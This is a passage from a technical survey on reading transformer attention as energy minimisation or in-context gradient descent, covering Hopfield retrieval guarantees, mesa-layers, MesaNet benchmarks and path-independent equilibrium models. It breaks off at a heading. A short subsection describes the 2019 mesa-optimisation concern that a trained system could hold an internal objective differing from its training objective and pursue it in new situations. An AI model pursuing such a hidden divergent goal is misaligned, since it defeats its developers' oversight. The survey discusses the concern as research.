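∇E(z) = z − Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ,  where pᵢ is proportional to exp(β xᵢ·z)

A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 cancels the old state and leaves

z ← Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ

This is softmax attention with the state as the query and the stored patterns as both keys and values.

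Ramsauer and colleagues derived the update with the same kind of tangent argument as Yang and colleagues, applied to the second term of the energy. The energy therefore falls at every update unless the state is already stationary, so such a large step is safe. The update also passes the symmetry test, because its Jacobian is β times the covariance matrix of the stored patterns, with the attention weights as probabilities, and covariance matrices are symmetric.

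Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the energy converges to its value at a stationary point and that the steps shrink to zero. Every limit point of the sequence of states is stationary, either a local minimum or a saddle point. If only finitely many stationary points have that energy, the state converges to one of them. Reading 3 therefore holds in full for this memory.

Their result for a single update needs the patterns to be well separated. The separation of pattern i is the gap between its dot product with itself and its largest dot product with any other pattern:

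Δᵢ = xᵢ·xᵢ − maxⱼ≠ᵢ xᵢ·xⱼ

Let M be the length of the longest pattern. The condition is

Δᵢ ≥ 2/(βN) + (1/β) ln( 2N(N − 1)βM² )

When it holds, the update maps the ball of radius 1/(βNM) around xᵢ into itself and is a contraction there, so the ball contains exactly one fixed point, xᵢ*. One update from a state z then satisfies

‖z_new − xᵢ*‖ ≤ 2βN(N − 1)M² exp( −β(Δᵢ − 2Mr) ) ‖z − xᵢ*‖

where r is the distance from xᵢ to z or to xᵢ*, whichever is larger. The factor in front of ‖z − xᵢ*‖ is exponentially small in the separation. If everything else stays the same, raising Δᵢ by 1/β divides it by about 2.7.

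People sometimes cite this result without its condition. For example, *Sequence Learning Using Equilibrium Propagation* (2022) cites a "theoretical guarantee" that the network converges to a steady state after a single update. The theorem guarantees only that one update brings the state close to the fixed point, and only if the pattern is well separated from the others and the state starts near it. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) adds that the fixed point only approximates the stored pattern, because softmax always gives the other patterns some weight, and that the state may settle on a mixture of several patterns.

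The separation condition also limits how many patterns the theorem covers. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the number of random patterns the memory can store grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the guaranteed number is small in their examples. With β = 1 and a failure probability of 0.1%, it is about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and, for shorter patterns, about 11 in 75 dimensions. These are lower bounds, so the actual capacity may be much higher.

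### One pattern, several patterns or all of them

Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of fixed point. A well-separated pattern has its own fixed point nearby. A group of similar patterns, far from all the others, shares a fixed point near the group's average, and they call this shared point a metastable state. If no pattern or group is well separated, there is a single fixed point near the average of all the patterns. They prove that the fixed point is unique if β times the squared distance from the overall average to the farthest pattern is below 1.

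Two stored patterns, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are enough to show the first and last kinds. Suppose the state starts at (0.9, 0.1), close to the first pattern. The scores are then 0.9 and 0.1, and the weight on the first pattern is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8β)). The first entry of the new state equals this weight, and the second entry is 1 minus it.

| β | First entry after one pass | First entry at the fixed point | Distance covered |
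|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.690 | 0.500 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.832 | 0.500 | 17% |
| 2.5 | 0.881 | 0.855 | 43% |
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.979 | 77% |
| 8 | 0.9983 | 0.9997 | 99% |

At β = 8 the theorem's condition requires a separation of 0.56, and the patterns satisfy it with a separation of 1. The bound guarantees that at most about a tenth of the distance to the stationary point remains after one pass, and the actual figure is 1.3%. At β = 1 the condition requires a separation of 2.39, so it fails. One pass still leaves most of the weight on the first pattern, but further passes reduce that weight to 0.59, 0.55 and 0.52 as the state approaches the average of the two patterns.

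The behaviour changes at β = 2. Let m be the difference between the two entries of the state. One pass turns m into

tanh(βm/2)

For positive u, tanh(u) is smaller than u. If β is at most 2, every pass therefore shrinks a positive m, and the state approaches the average, m = 0. If β is above 2, the slope at m = 0, which is β/2, is greater than 1, so passes move the state away from the average and towards one of two new fixed points. With β = 4 the map is tanh(2m), the earlier example with fixed points at 0 and about ±0.96. Ramsauer and colleagues' general condition gives the same threshold, because each pattern's squared distance from the average is ½, and β × ½ is below 1 exactly when β is below 2.

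One pass is least accurate near the threshold at β = 2, where the first entry is still about 0.56 after a hundred passes. The separation condition holds only when β is at least about 3.7, so the theorem does not cover values between 2 and 3.7, even though each pattern has its own fixed point there.

The numbers in a real attention head are less favourable than those in the last row of the table. In BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018, each head works with vectors of 64 numbers and up to 512 tokens, which makes β equal to 1/8. Suppose that all the keys have length 8 (entries of typical size 1), that one key is perpendicular to all the others, and that the others average to zero. The separation of that one key is then 64, while the condition requires about 122. A state that starts exactly on this key gives it a weight of 0.85 in the first pass. If we repeat the update with the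 same keys, the weight falls to 0.64, 0.25, 0.015 and 0.002, at which point the state is almost the average of all the keys. In this idealised case, a single pass is useful because it stops far from the fixed point, while most of the weight is still on the right token.

Ramsauer and colleagues measured how widely trained BERT heads spread their attention. For each head, they counted the fewest tokens needed to reach 90% of the total attention weight and took the median over many texts. They sorted the heads by this median into four classes, which for 512 tokens are more than 256, 65 to 256, 17 to 64, and 16 or fewer. In the first layer, most heads averaged over more than half the tokens. Heads in layers 3 to 5 often averaged over large subsets, those in layers 6 to 8 over small ones, and those in the last layers over medium-sized ones. They conclude that the heads operate mostly in metastable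 states.

The strongest one-step result, retrieval of a single pattern, therefore applies to at most some of these heads, and even the smallest class allows an average over 16 tokens. The counts also come from one pass through each head, whereas the kind of fixed point depends on where repeated passes would lead. In the BERT-sized example, one pass puts 85% of the weight on a single token, although the fixed point is close to the global average. The measurements therefore don't show that one pass ends near a stationary point.

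### Why the guarantee does not carry over to self-attention

The theorem applies when the stored patterns stay fixed while the state changes. In self-attention, every token is both a query and a stored pattern, so one pass changes the stored patterns along with the state.

The two-pattern example shows the effect. Let the tokens start at (1, 0) and (0, 1), use each as query, key and value, and update both in every pass. If m is again the difference between the entries of the first token, one pass turns it into

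m · tanh(βm²/2)

This is smaller than m for every positive m and every β. The decline is easy to miss at first, because at β = 8 the first pass lowers m only from 1 to 0.9993. But each pass brings the stored patterns slightly closer together, so the next pass blurs them slightly more. It takes roughly 110 passes for m to fall by half, and after four or five more the tokens are practically identical. One pass at β = 8 therefore comes very close to the fixed point if the patterns are fixed, but covers very little of the distance if they move. This is a slow version of the token collapse that Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved for stacked attention. The energies that cover all the tokens at once need the further assumptions discussed earlier.

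The values cause a second difficulty, because in the memory they are the stored patterns themselves. Ramsauer and colleagues obtain transformer attention by multiplying the retrieved pattern by a value matrix, and note that self-attention replaces the product of the key and value matrices with a separate value matrix. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* and *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* both state an exact match between the memory update and attention only for a single head whose projection matrices are all the identity.

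With other value matrices, the output need not be near any fixed point. Suppose the patterns stay the same but the values are their negatives. From (0.9, 0.1) at β = 8, one pass gives about (−0.998, −0.002). The next gives about (−0.0003, −0.9997), and further passes keep alternating between two such states. The only fixed point is at (−0.5, −0.5). This is not a problem for a trained layer, because its output does not return to the same layer as a query. The layer can retrieve the right token in one pass and output a completely different vector.

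The skip connection also changes the step, because a transformer adds the attention output to the old state, whereas the Hopfield update replaces the old state. Starting from (0.9, 0.1) at β = 8, the addition gives (1.898, 0.102), which is farther from the fixed point (0.9997, 0.0003) than the starting state was. Adding the old state cancels the gradient of ½‖z‖², leaving a gradient step on the logarithmic term alone. Like Ren and colleagues' free energy, that term has no minimum, so the state can grow without limit unless a normalisation stops it. The theorem does not cover the normalised update.

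The guarantee fits best where the keys stay fixed. Ramsauer and colleagues designed such layers, which match a query against a learned or external set of patterns. Encoder-decoder attention, used in translation models, also comes closer to this condition, because the decoder's tokens attend to vectors the encoder has already computed.

### Solving further than one step

If one pass stops short of a fixed point, a designer can keep iterating. The Hopfield layer by Ramsauer and colleagues has an option to repeat the update a set number of times, or until the state changes by less than a threshold. It applies the value matrix only after the last update, and the extra passes need no extra parameters.

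Bal (2021), in *Deep Implicit Attention*, went further and built an attention layer as a deep equilibrium model. The design comes from the physics of spins, which are small magnets that influence one another. Mean-field theory replaces all the influences on one spin with their average effect. Each spin's average state then depends on the average states of the others, which leads to a fixed-point equation:

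zᵢ = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼzⱼ − c(zᵢ) + xᵢ

Here the input xᵢ acts like an external magnetic field on spin i, and the matrices Jᵢⱼ determine how the spins influence one another. The correction c compensates for a spin's influence on itself through its neighbours. Computing c exactly takes time proportional to N³d³ for N spins with d entries each, so Bal replaced it with a small neural network and ran a numerical solver on the equation for at most 40 iterations.

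Bal interprets an ordinary transformer block as one rough step on such an equation. The softmax weights and the value matrix take the place of J, the skip connection supplies xᵢ, and Bal hypothesizes that the feedforward layer approximates the correction. Bal had earlier described softmax attention as one large gradient step on an energy, but later found that interpretation "kind of forced" because it did not explain the skip connections and feedforward layers.

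The mean-field account also has a gap, because its fixed-point equation may have no solution. This can happen when the correction is left out, the softmax weights are held fixed, and the value matrix is the identity. If all the tokens start at 1, their average is 1 and the skip connection adds another 1, so successive passes give 2, 3, 4 and so on. No fixed point exists for this input. A value matrix that halves every vector would give a fixed point at 2, but ordinary training does not restrict the value matrix in this way.

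Bal tested the equilibrium layer only on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A 26,000-parameter network with convolutional layers before the attention reached about 99.1% accuracy. Bal gives no result for the same network with a single pass, so the experiment shows that such a layer can be trained, but not that solving the equation improves on one step.

Mathur, Doan and colleagues (2025), in *Change of Thought*, do make that comparison. Their SELF-Transformer iterates the attention inside each layer instead of iterating the whole block. Every pass computes new queries and keys from the current state, while the values always come from the layer's original input:

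Z ← softmax( Z W_Q W_Kᵀ Zᵀ / √d ) X W_V

The iteration updates each token until its relative change falls below a tolerance, and runs for at most 100 passes. The feedforward layer and the normalisation are applied only after it ends. The one-step theorem does not apply, because the keys are not fixed and differ from the values.

Mathur and colleagues describe the iteration as provably convergent, citing a bound on how much attention can amplify differences. Convergence by contraction requires the constant in that bound to be below 1, which they assume but do not show. In practice, the iteration in a small model with four heads converged on all but two of 60,000 MNIST images, taking about five passes on average and never more than 22. They saw similar numbers in a model with random weights, so the quick convergence did not come from training.

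The fixed points may carry little information. In the MNIST model, all tokens converged to the same representation within each head. Without a mask, the update always has one such fixed point. If all tokens are identical, their queries and keys are identical too, so the attention weights are equal and every token receives the plain average of the values. One shared representation can be enough to classify a digit, but a model that needs to give a different answer at each position would have to avoid this fixed point.

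The number of passes is also a poor measure of how close the first one came. With fixed patterns and β = 8, the first pass in the two-pattern example covers 99% of the distance, but meeting a tolerance of 0.0001 takes three passes in total. An average of five passes could therefore include a very good first step or a poor one.

Two small experiments compare the iterated layer with a single pass. In one, the input is a pair of tokens, a separator, the first token again and a blank, and the model has to fill the blank with the second token. After 100 epochs, a one-layer SELF-Transformer reached 91.1% accuracy and an ordinary one-layer transformer reached 63.1%. On MNIST, the accuracies were above 97% and 96%.

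The large gap on the token task shows that extra passes can help, but not that a single pass is insufficient. The missing token always appears earlier at the same position, so a layer with position information could copy it, and the ordinary model may have trained poorly. The iterated model also used more computation, so a comparison with two or three passes, or with an ordinary transformer of two or three layers, would help separate the benefit of reaching a fixed point from that of additional processing.

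The larger benchmarks are weaker evidence. Mathur and colleagues compare their language model with published scores for other models instead of training a single-pass version under the same conditions. Their average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, is 88.4% in the results table but 85.7% in the conclusion. Their score on SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, is 95.2% in the table but 91.8% in the conclusion. On the image benchmark ImageNet, they report 86.3% for the iterated model and 84.6% for a standard vision transformer. They describe the two designs as equal in size but list 58 million parameters for one and 86 million for the other.

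## Attention as gradient descent on the examples in the prompt

The energies discussed so far are functions of the hidden state. Another line of research studies in-context learning, in which a transformer gets better at a task from examples in the prompt while its weights stay the same. On this account, attention layers fit an implicit linear model to the examples, and the objective is that model's error on them. This error has a simple formula, and minimising it often solves the task, so readings 3, 4 and 5 can all be tested.

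### One attention layer as one gradient step

Suppose a prompt contains N examples, each a vector xᵢ paired with a number yᵢ, followed by a query x whose y is missing. A linear model with weights w predicts w·x. Half of its mean squared error on the examples is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

From w = 0, one gradient step of size η gives w = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for the query becomes

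w·x = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

The right-hand side is a linear attention layer, which omits the softmax and uses the raw scores as attention weights. The inputs are the keys and the outputs are the values. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2023) gives weights that make such a layer compute this expression exactly. Each token contains both xᵢ and yᵢ. The key and query matrices keep only the x part, the value matrix keeps only the y part with its sign reversed, and an output matrix multiplies the result by η/N. Flipping the sign of the query token's y entry at the end gives the prediction.

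For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, the scores are 3 and 6, so the sum is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. With η = 0.4, the layer multiplies this by η/2 = 0.2 and predicts 6, which is correct because y is twice x in both examples. With η = 0.2, it predicts 3. Softmax attention would give the two examples weights of 0.05 and 0.95 and return 3.9. It could not return more than 4 for any query, because its output is a weighted average of 2 and 4.

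The layer also updates the examples by subtracting the new model's prediction from each yᵢ, leaving the residual. With η = 0.2, the new w is 1, and the outputs 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. A second identical layer fits these residuals and raises w to 1.5, so repeated passes predict 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on towards 6. The layer leaves the tokens unchanged exactly when the gradient of L is zero, so its fixed points are the stationary points of a stated objective, as reading 3 requires.

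This is consistent with the symmetry test. A pass is a gradient step in w, which the network does not store as a parameter. It is not a gradient step on any function of the whole hidden state, because the query token receives information from the examples and sends none back.

### Why one step usually falls short

One step was enough in the example because 0.4 is the right step size for that prompt. The curvature of L (its second derivative) is the average of x², here 2.5, and a step size of 1/2.5 = 0.4 reaches the minimum in one step. But the trained weights fix the step size, while the curvature varies from prompt to prompt. The examples (2, 4) and (4, 8) follow the same rule but have a curvature of 10, so a step size of 0.4 gives w = 8 instead of 2.

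With more than one input dimension, no single step size may fit even one prompt. Suppose that the loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, with the correct weights at (1, 1):

L(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½ · 0.1 · (w₂ − 1)²

From zero, a step of size 1 leads to (1, 0.1), where the first weight is correct and the second is 90% too small. A step of size 10 leads to (10, 1), where the second weight is correct but the first is ten times too large. The single step that lowers the loss most has a size of about 1.01. It reduces the loss from 0.55 to 0.04 but leaves the second weight at only 0.10, so a query that depends mainly on the second input would get a poor prediction despite the low loss. Each step of size 1 reduces the remaining error in the second weight by a tenth, so it takes 22 steps to bring that error below 10%.

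A preconditioned step avoids the compromise by multiplying the gradient by a matrix, which can give each direction its own step size. Step sizes of 1 and 10 would solve this problem in one step. A layer's weights can include such a matrix, but it has to be the same matrix for every prompt.

### What a single layer learns

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training arrives at the constructed weights. They trained one linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples of ten numbers and its own random w, and drew new problems for every update. They built a second layer by hand, using the step size that worked best on 10,000 problems. They then compared the two layers' predictions on another 10,000 problems, along with how each prediction changed with the query, which reveals the implicit w. After training, the two layers had the same loss, and the cosine similarity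 between their implicit w's was close to 1.

Different computations can give similar outputs, so they compared the weights too. After they corrected a difference in scale that doesn't affect the output, the average of the trained and constructed weights performed as well as either set alone. Both layers also got worse in the same way on inputs up to twice as large as those in training. Layers trained on only 128 fixed problems did not align with gradient descent, but layers trained on a few thousand matched it almost perfectly.

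Two proofs explain the result. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, assumed that the inputs and the true weights come from standard normal distributions, with optional noise in y. Among all settings of a single linear attention head, the one with the lowest expected error then takes one gradient step from zero. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, allowed the inputs to vary more in some directions than in others. The optimum is then a preconditioned step, whose size in a direction with variance λᵢ is

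1 / ( λᵢ (N + 1)/N + (1/N) Σₖ λₖ )

For variances of 1 and 0.1 and 20 examples, the step sizes are 0.90 and 6.25. As the number of examples grows, they approach 1 and 10. The last term in the denominator shortens the steps when there are few examples, because the prompt is then a less reliable guide to the true weights.

"Optimal" here means the best this one layer can do. If all d directions have variance 1, the formula reduces to N/(N + d + 1), and the best step leaves a fraction (d + 1)/(N + d + 1) of the average squared error. In ten dimensions, 52% of the error remains with ten examples and 10% with 100, and getting below 1% takes more than a thousand. But ten examples without noise already determine w exactly, so a full solution would have no error. Reading 4 therefore holds only for long prompts, even in the setting where the theory is cleanest.

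Mahankali and colleagues explain that the gap arises because one linear layer cannot compute the best possible predictor for their data, which is ridge regression (squared error plus a penalty on large weights). Ridge regression requires inverting a matrix built from the examples, while the layer's implicit weights are only a simple polynomial in the examples. The researchers also found that the optimal layer still takes a gradient descent step on the linear regression loss when y depends nonlinearly on x, provided the data meet certain symmetry conditions. A single layer therefore descends this loss largely because its architecture cannot compute anything better, so the match is only limited evidence about larger networks.

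### Several layers, or one layer repeated

Von Oswald and colleagues also repeatedly applied the layer they had trained for a single pass. Its predictions quickly diverged, as did those of gradient descent with the same step size. A step size that is best on average for one pass can be too large to repeat on some prompts. With the examples (2, 4) and (4, 8), each step of 0.4 multiplies the error in w by −3. When they scaled every update by 0.75, both the layer and gradient descent lowered the loss steadily for 50 passes.

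Layers that had practised being repeated did better. A linear layer trained to run twice outperformed two steps of gradient descent, and it matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++. Besides updating the y part of each token, GD++ transforms the inputs:

xⱼ ← xⱼ − γ Σᵢ xᵢ (xᵢ·xⱼ)

This changes a curvature λ of the summed (not averaged) error into λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.5, curvatures of 1 and 0.1 become 0.25 and 0.09. Their ratio drops from 10 to 2.8, so the next gradient step can make reasonable progress in both directions. Five layers with separate weights also matched GD++, but only after the researchers tuned ten numbers, a step size and a γ for each layer. Averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer preserved accuracy. The evidence for five layers is therefore mostly that the outputs agree, which is weaker than the evidence for one layer.

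The theory is also less complete for models with several layers. Ahn and colleagues characterise the best two-layer model only under restrictions on its weights. For deeper models, they show that several steps of preconditioned gradient descent correspond to a critical point of the training loss, which need not be the best solution.

Weight tying makes a stronger theorem possible. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, studied one linear layer that runs L times, again with most of its weights set to zero in advance. They proved that the best such layer performs L steps of preconditioned gradient descent, and that idealised training gets close to it when the inputs have equal variance in every direction. Their theorem assumes

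8Ld²/√N ≤ 1/2²ᴸ

For two passes and ten dimensions, this requires at least 655 million examples in the prompt. In the experiments, the layer learned nearly the predicted weights with very short prompts, even with fewer examples than dimensions, so the condition seems to come from the proof technique. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) shows that a looped linear transformer can run gradient descent without so many examples if the curvatures are not too unequal. The error after T passes is at most proportional to exp(−T/2κ), where κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. For κ = 10, the bound falls to 1% of its initial value after 93 passes.

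Gatmiry and colleagues also trained layers with two or five passes and then ran them for many more. The loss kept falling, including on inputs from a different distribution. This is good evidence that the layers had learned an iterative procedure and were approaching the solution, since we wouldn't expect a computation tailored to a fixed number of passes to improve with more.

Letting a model generate intermediate tokens can serve the same purpose as adding layers. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) studies a one-layer linear transformer that must output w itself. If it must answer immediately, the best such model takes one gradient step of size N/(N + d + 1), the same as in Ahn and colleagues' formula. If it can first generate intermediate estimates of w as new tokens and use them as input, it can learn to take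 one gradient step per token and recover w almost exactly.

Ordinary transformers appear to go faster than gradient descent. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained a GPT-2-style model with softmax and masking on regression prompts. They then fitted a separate output layer to each depth, which showed what the model could predict at that point. They compared these predictions with successive iterations of gradient descent and of a Newton-type method that improves an estimate M of the inverse of S, the matrix of summed products of the inputs:

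M ← 2M − MSM

In a single direction, each Newton iteration squares the fraction of the error that remains. Starting from 0.9, six iterations give 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19, 0.03 and 0.001. Gradient descent that removes a tenth of the error per step needs 64 steps to reach 0.001. Fu and colleagues found that each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and that very unequal curvatures hardly slowed the model down. Some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps.

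Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out this method with one layer per iteration, plus a few extra layers. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, showed that two linear attention layers are enough for one Newton step of matrix inversion. Neither construction explains three iterations per layer, so the comparison shows how fast the transformer progresses but not how it does so. Fu and colleagues also note that a later paper found a variant of gradient descent that implicitly approximates the inverse and converges about as fast, which makes the contrast with gradient descent less sharp.

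The match also weakens when softmax and layer normalisation are restored. In the experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, a single softmax head could not match one gradient step. Two heads came much closer, because training gave them nearly opposite weights and their difference behaved roughly like linear attention. Layer normalisation lowered both accuracy and agreement with gradient descent. A feedforward layer fits the gradient descent account better. Placed before the attention layer, it can turn the inputs into features, and attention then takes a gradient step for a linear model of those features. The researchers used this arrangement to fit sine waves, which a linear model of the raw input cannot fit.

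### Solving the regression inside one layer

If attention takes one step towards the best linear model, a designer could build a layer that goes all the way. Von Oswald and colleagues had suggested treating an attention layer as the solution of a fully optimised regression loss, and cited Bai and colleagues' equilibrium paper among the ways to do it. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, then built such a layer and called it the mesa-layer. For each token, it finds the matrix Φ that minimises

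½ Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ‖Φ‖²/(2λ)

over all tokens so far, and returns Φq. The keys are the inputs of the regression, the values are its targets, and the second term penalises large weights. The solution is

Φq = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) (Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ q

Without the inverse, this would be linear attention. In the earlier example, the first sum is 10 and the second is 5, so with a very weak penalty the layer predicts (10/5) × 3 = 6. This requires no choice of step size. For the prompt (2, 4) and (4, 8), the sums are 40 and 20, and the prediction is again 6. In several dimensions, the inverse divides each direction by its own curvature, computed from the prompt.

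The layer updates the inverse from one token to the next with only a few extra matrix and vector products per token. But it has to process the tokens in order, and modern chips train models efficiently only if they can handle many tokens at once. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) removed this obstacle with a layer that never forms the inverse. It solves (Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ + Λ)q* = q for q*, where Λ sets the penalty, using the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver for equations of this kind. It then applies linear attention to q*. Learned forget gates reduce the weight of older tokens.

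The new design allows a direct comparison between one step and a full solution. With zero solver iterations, the layer becomes gated linear attention (GLA), which amounts to one gradient step from zero on the same weighted regression loss. DeltaNet, another alternative to softmax attention, takes a gradient step on the error of each new token as it arrives. Von Oswald and colleagues trained models of each kind with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of text, and used the same data and the same surrounding architecture throughout:

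| Layer | Treatment of the regression | Perplexity, government reports | Long-range reasoning | Recall from the prompt | Unscrambling words, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLA | One step for all tokens | 9.99 | 44.3% | 39.6% | 7.3% |
| Gated DeltaNet | One step per new token | 9.88 | 44.8% | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| MesaNet | Full solution | 9.80 | 45.0% | 41.8% | 10.1% |
| Softmax attention | None stated | 9.69 | 45.5% | 52.3% | 7.0% |

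Solving the regression fully improved every measure in the table, but most only slightly. Perplexity was about 2% lower than with GLA. The largest relative gain was on the unscrambling task, which depends most directly on learning from examples. Softmax attention was still far better at recalling facts from the prompt, because this requires looking up one particular token, which a linear fit to all the tokens does poorly.

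The choice of objective mattered more than how accurately it was minimised. The original mesa-layer also solved its regression exactly, but it could not train with forget gates, so its loss gave old tokens as much weight as recent ones. At about 400 million parameters, its perplexity was about 23% higher than the new version's.

Computing the full solution with k solver iterations takes roughly k times as many operations per layer as linear attention, and the main models used 30 iterations. The slowdown was smaller than the increase in operations, because moving data in and out of memory takes much of the time when a model generates text. A stopping rule based on the remaining error reduced the average to about nine iterations without hurting performance. Reducing the number of iterations equally for all heads hurt performance most late in the text, because one or two heads in each layer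 have equations that become harder to solve as the text grows.

### The dispute over pretrained language models

The regression experiments train a model on prompts made of examples, whereas a language model learns from ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the regression experiments are therefore weak evidence about language models. They distinguish two easily confused hypotheses. The first is that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent, which the constructions prove for particular tasks. The second is that the weights produced by pretraining on text do so for any well-defined task, which does not follow from the first.

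They also compare the construction with the weights of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. For a model of that size, the construction would need key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because rotating the space of token vectors makes sparse matrices dense without changing what a linear attention layer computes. More convincingly, they point out that the construction divides by the number of examples but doesn't specify how a model would determine that number or what it would do without any examples.

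One behavioural test is to reorder the examples. Full-batch gradient descent averages over all examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied considerably, and more than those of a model fine-tuned on the examples with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, which can both depend on the order.

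This rules out plain gradient descent on the whole set of examples, but not every gradient-based procedure. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues show that masking changes the algorithm. A single masked layer can still give the last token a correct gradient step, since that token sees all the examples. When several layers are stacked, however, each example's remainder depends only on the examples before it. The resulting procedure is biased and would be sensitive to the order of the examples, and they expect it to be slower than ordinary gradient descent.

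Shen and colleagues also compared the two kinds of learning directly. They gave LLaMA-7B between one and eight examples from four classification datasets, either in the prompt or as data for fine-tuning. Then they measured accuracy and the overlap between the ten most probable next tokens. The outputs from prompting and fine-tuning agreed less than the outputs from prompts with the same examples in different orders. Prompting was usually more accurate. On news classification, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512.

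These results are strong evidence against Dai and colleagues' proposal that a prompt works like fine-tuning the model. They are less direct evidence about the construction, in which the fitted weights exist only in the hidden state. Shen and colleagues tried to test this case by fine-tuning a single value matrix, but in the construction that matrix holds at most the starting point of the implicit model. They also trained for 200 epochs, while the construction takes one step per layer. They acknowledge that they could not search all possible sub-models, and conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

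The later paper *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* drops the special training prompts and trains models only to predict the next element of a sequence, as language models do, although the sequences come from simulated dynamical systems rather than text. The construction needs each token to contain both an input and its successor, and training produced such tokens. A simple linear readout could recover the previous observation almost perfectly from the output of the first layer.

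The same paper proposes the mesa-layer as a test. If trained transformers approximate least squares, a layer that computes it exactly should improve them. The 2025 language results on this test are mixed. MesaNet beat the linear alternatives and had about the same average perplexity as the softmax transformer, but it did much worse at recall. Softmax attention in a language model therefore does something useful that a linear regression on keys and values doesn't capture. Even a better score wouldn't have proved that transformers approximate least squares, because a layer can improve a model without resembling the layer it replaces.

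### Two meanings of mesa-optimisation

Von Oswald and colleagues call the learned procedure mesa-optimisation, a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). There it refers to a trained system that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this internal objective may differ from the one used in training, so the system could perform well in training and then competently pursue something else in a new situation.

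The regression results loosely fit the first half of this definition. Training produces a procedure that lowers an objective during the forward pass, and in the sequence experiments nobody explicitly asked for it. But the procedure searches only over the weights of a linear model, and it computes each gradient step from a formula without comparing candidates. The objective is the error on the examples in the current prompt, and the network starts again with the next prompt. Lowering that error usually improves the prediction for the query, so it also serves the training objective.

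They also fail in a different way. When the inputs were larger than in training, the layer's loss rose steeply, exactly as it did for gradient descent with the same step size. The layer still took a step towards fitting the examples, but the step was too large. The experiments don't test whether a network could acquire an objective that conflicts with its training, or one that persists from one prompt to the next.

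MesaNet is even further from the 2019 definition, because its designers wrote the optimiser themselves. Von Oswald and colleagues make this point when they relate it to mesa-optimisation, saying that training discovers the objectives but not the optimisers. Training sets the matrices that produce the keys, values and queries, along with the gates and the penalty. These determine which regression each head solves, while the conjugate gradient solver stays the same.

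## Whether models that repeat one block settle, and whether settling helps

For in-context regression, researchers know the objective and can calculate how close one pass comes to its minimum. They have no such formula for a looped model trained on text or puzzles, but they can still test readings 2 and 5 by running the model for more passes. They can check whether the fixed-point error falls, whether different starting states lead to the same point, and whether accuracy rises as the error falls. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, since a map that ignores the question can still settle without answering it correctly.

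### Path independence

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) made the test of starting states systematic in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. They call a model path independent on an input if it ends in the same long-run behaviour from every starting state. Repeating z + 1 is not path independent, because the result depends on the starting value and the number of passes, while repeating (z + 1)/2 converges to 1 from any start. A model that always ends in the same cycle also qualifies, so the property does not require a fixed point.

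They proposed that, among models that fit their training data, the path-independent ones gain more from extra passes. To test this, they used tasks with adjustable difficulty. In one, the model reads a string of bits and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd, so that 1011 becomes 1101. They trained models on 10,000 strings of 32 bits and tested them on strings of other lengths. In another task, they trained models to solve 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 cells and tested them on larger ones.

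Anil and colleagues score a model by first solving for the fixed points of several inputs, starting from z = 0. They then solve each input again, starting from the fixed point of a different input. This is a difficult start because that state already encodes the answer to another problem. The score is the average cosine similarity between the old and new solutions, so a model that always returns to the same state for a given input scores 1.

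The score correlated strongly with accuracy when models ran for far more passes than in training. Path-independent models kept improving, while the others got worse beyond the number of passes used in training. Anil and colleagues also manipulated path independence during training on the bit strings. Random starting states or a randomly varying number of solver steps improved accuracy on harder cases, and penalizing agreement between the solutions reduced it. Random starts might help for other reasons too, but the penalty acts directly on path independence, so a causal link is plausible, at least for small models on artificial problems.

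### Large looped language models

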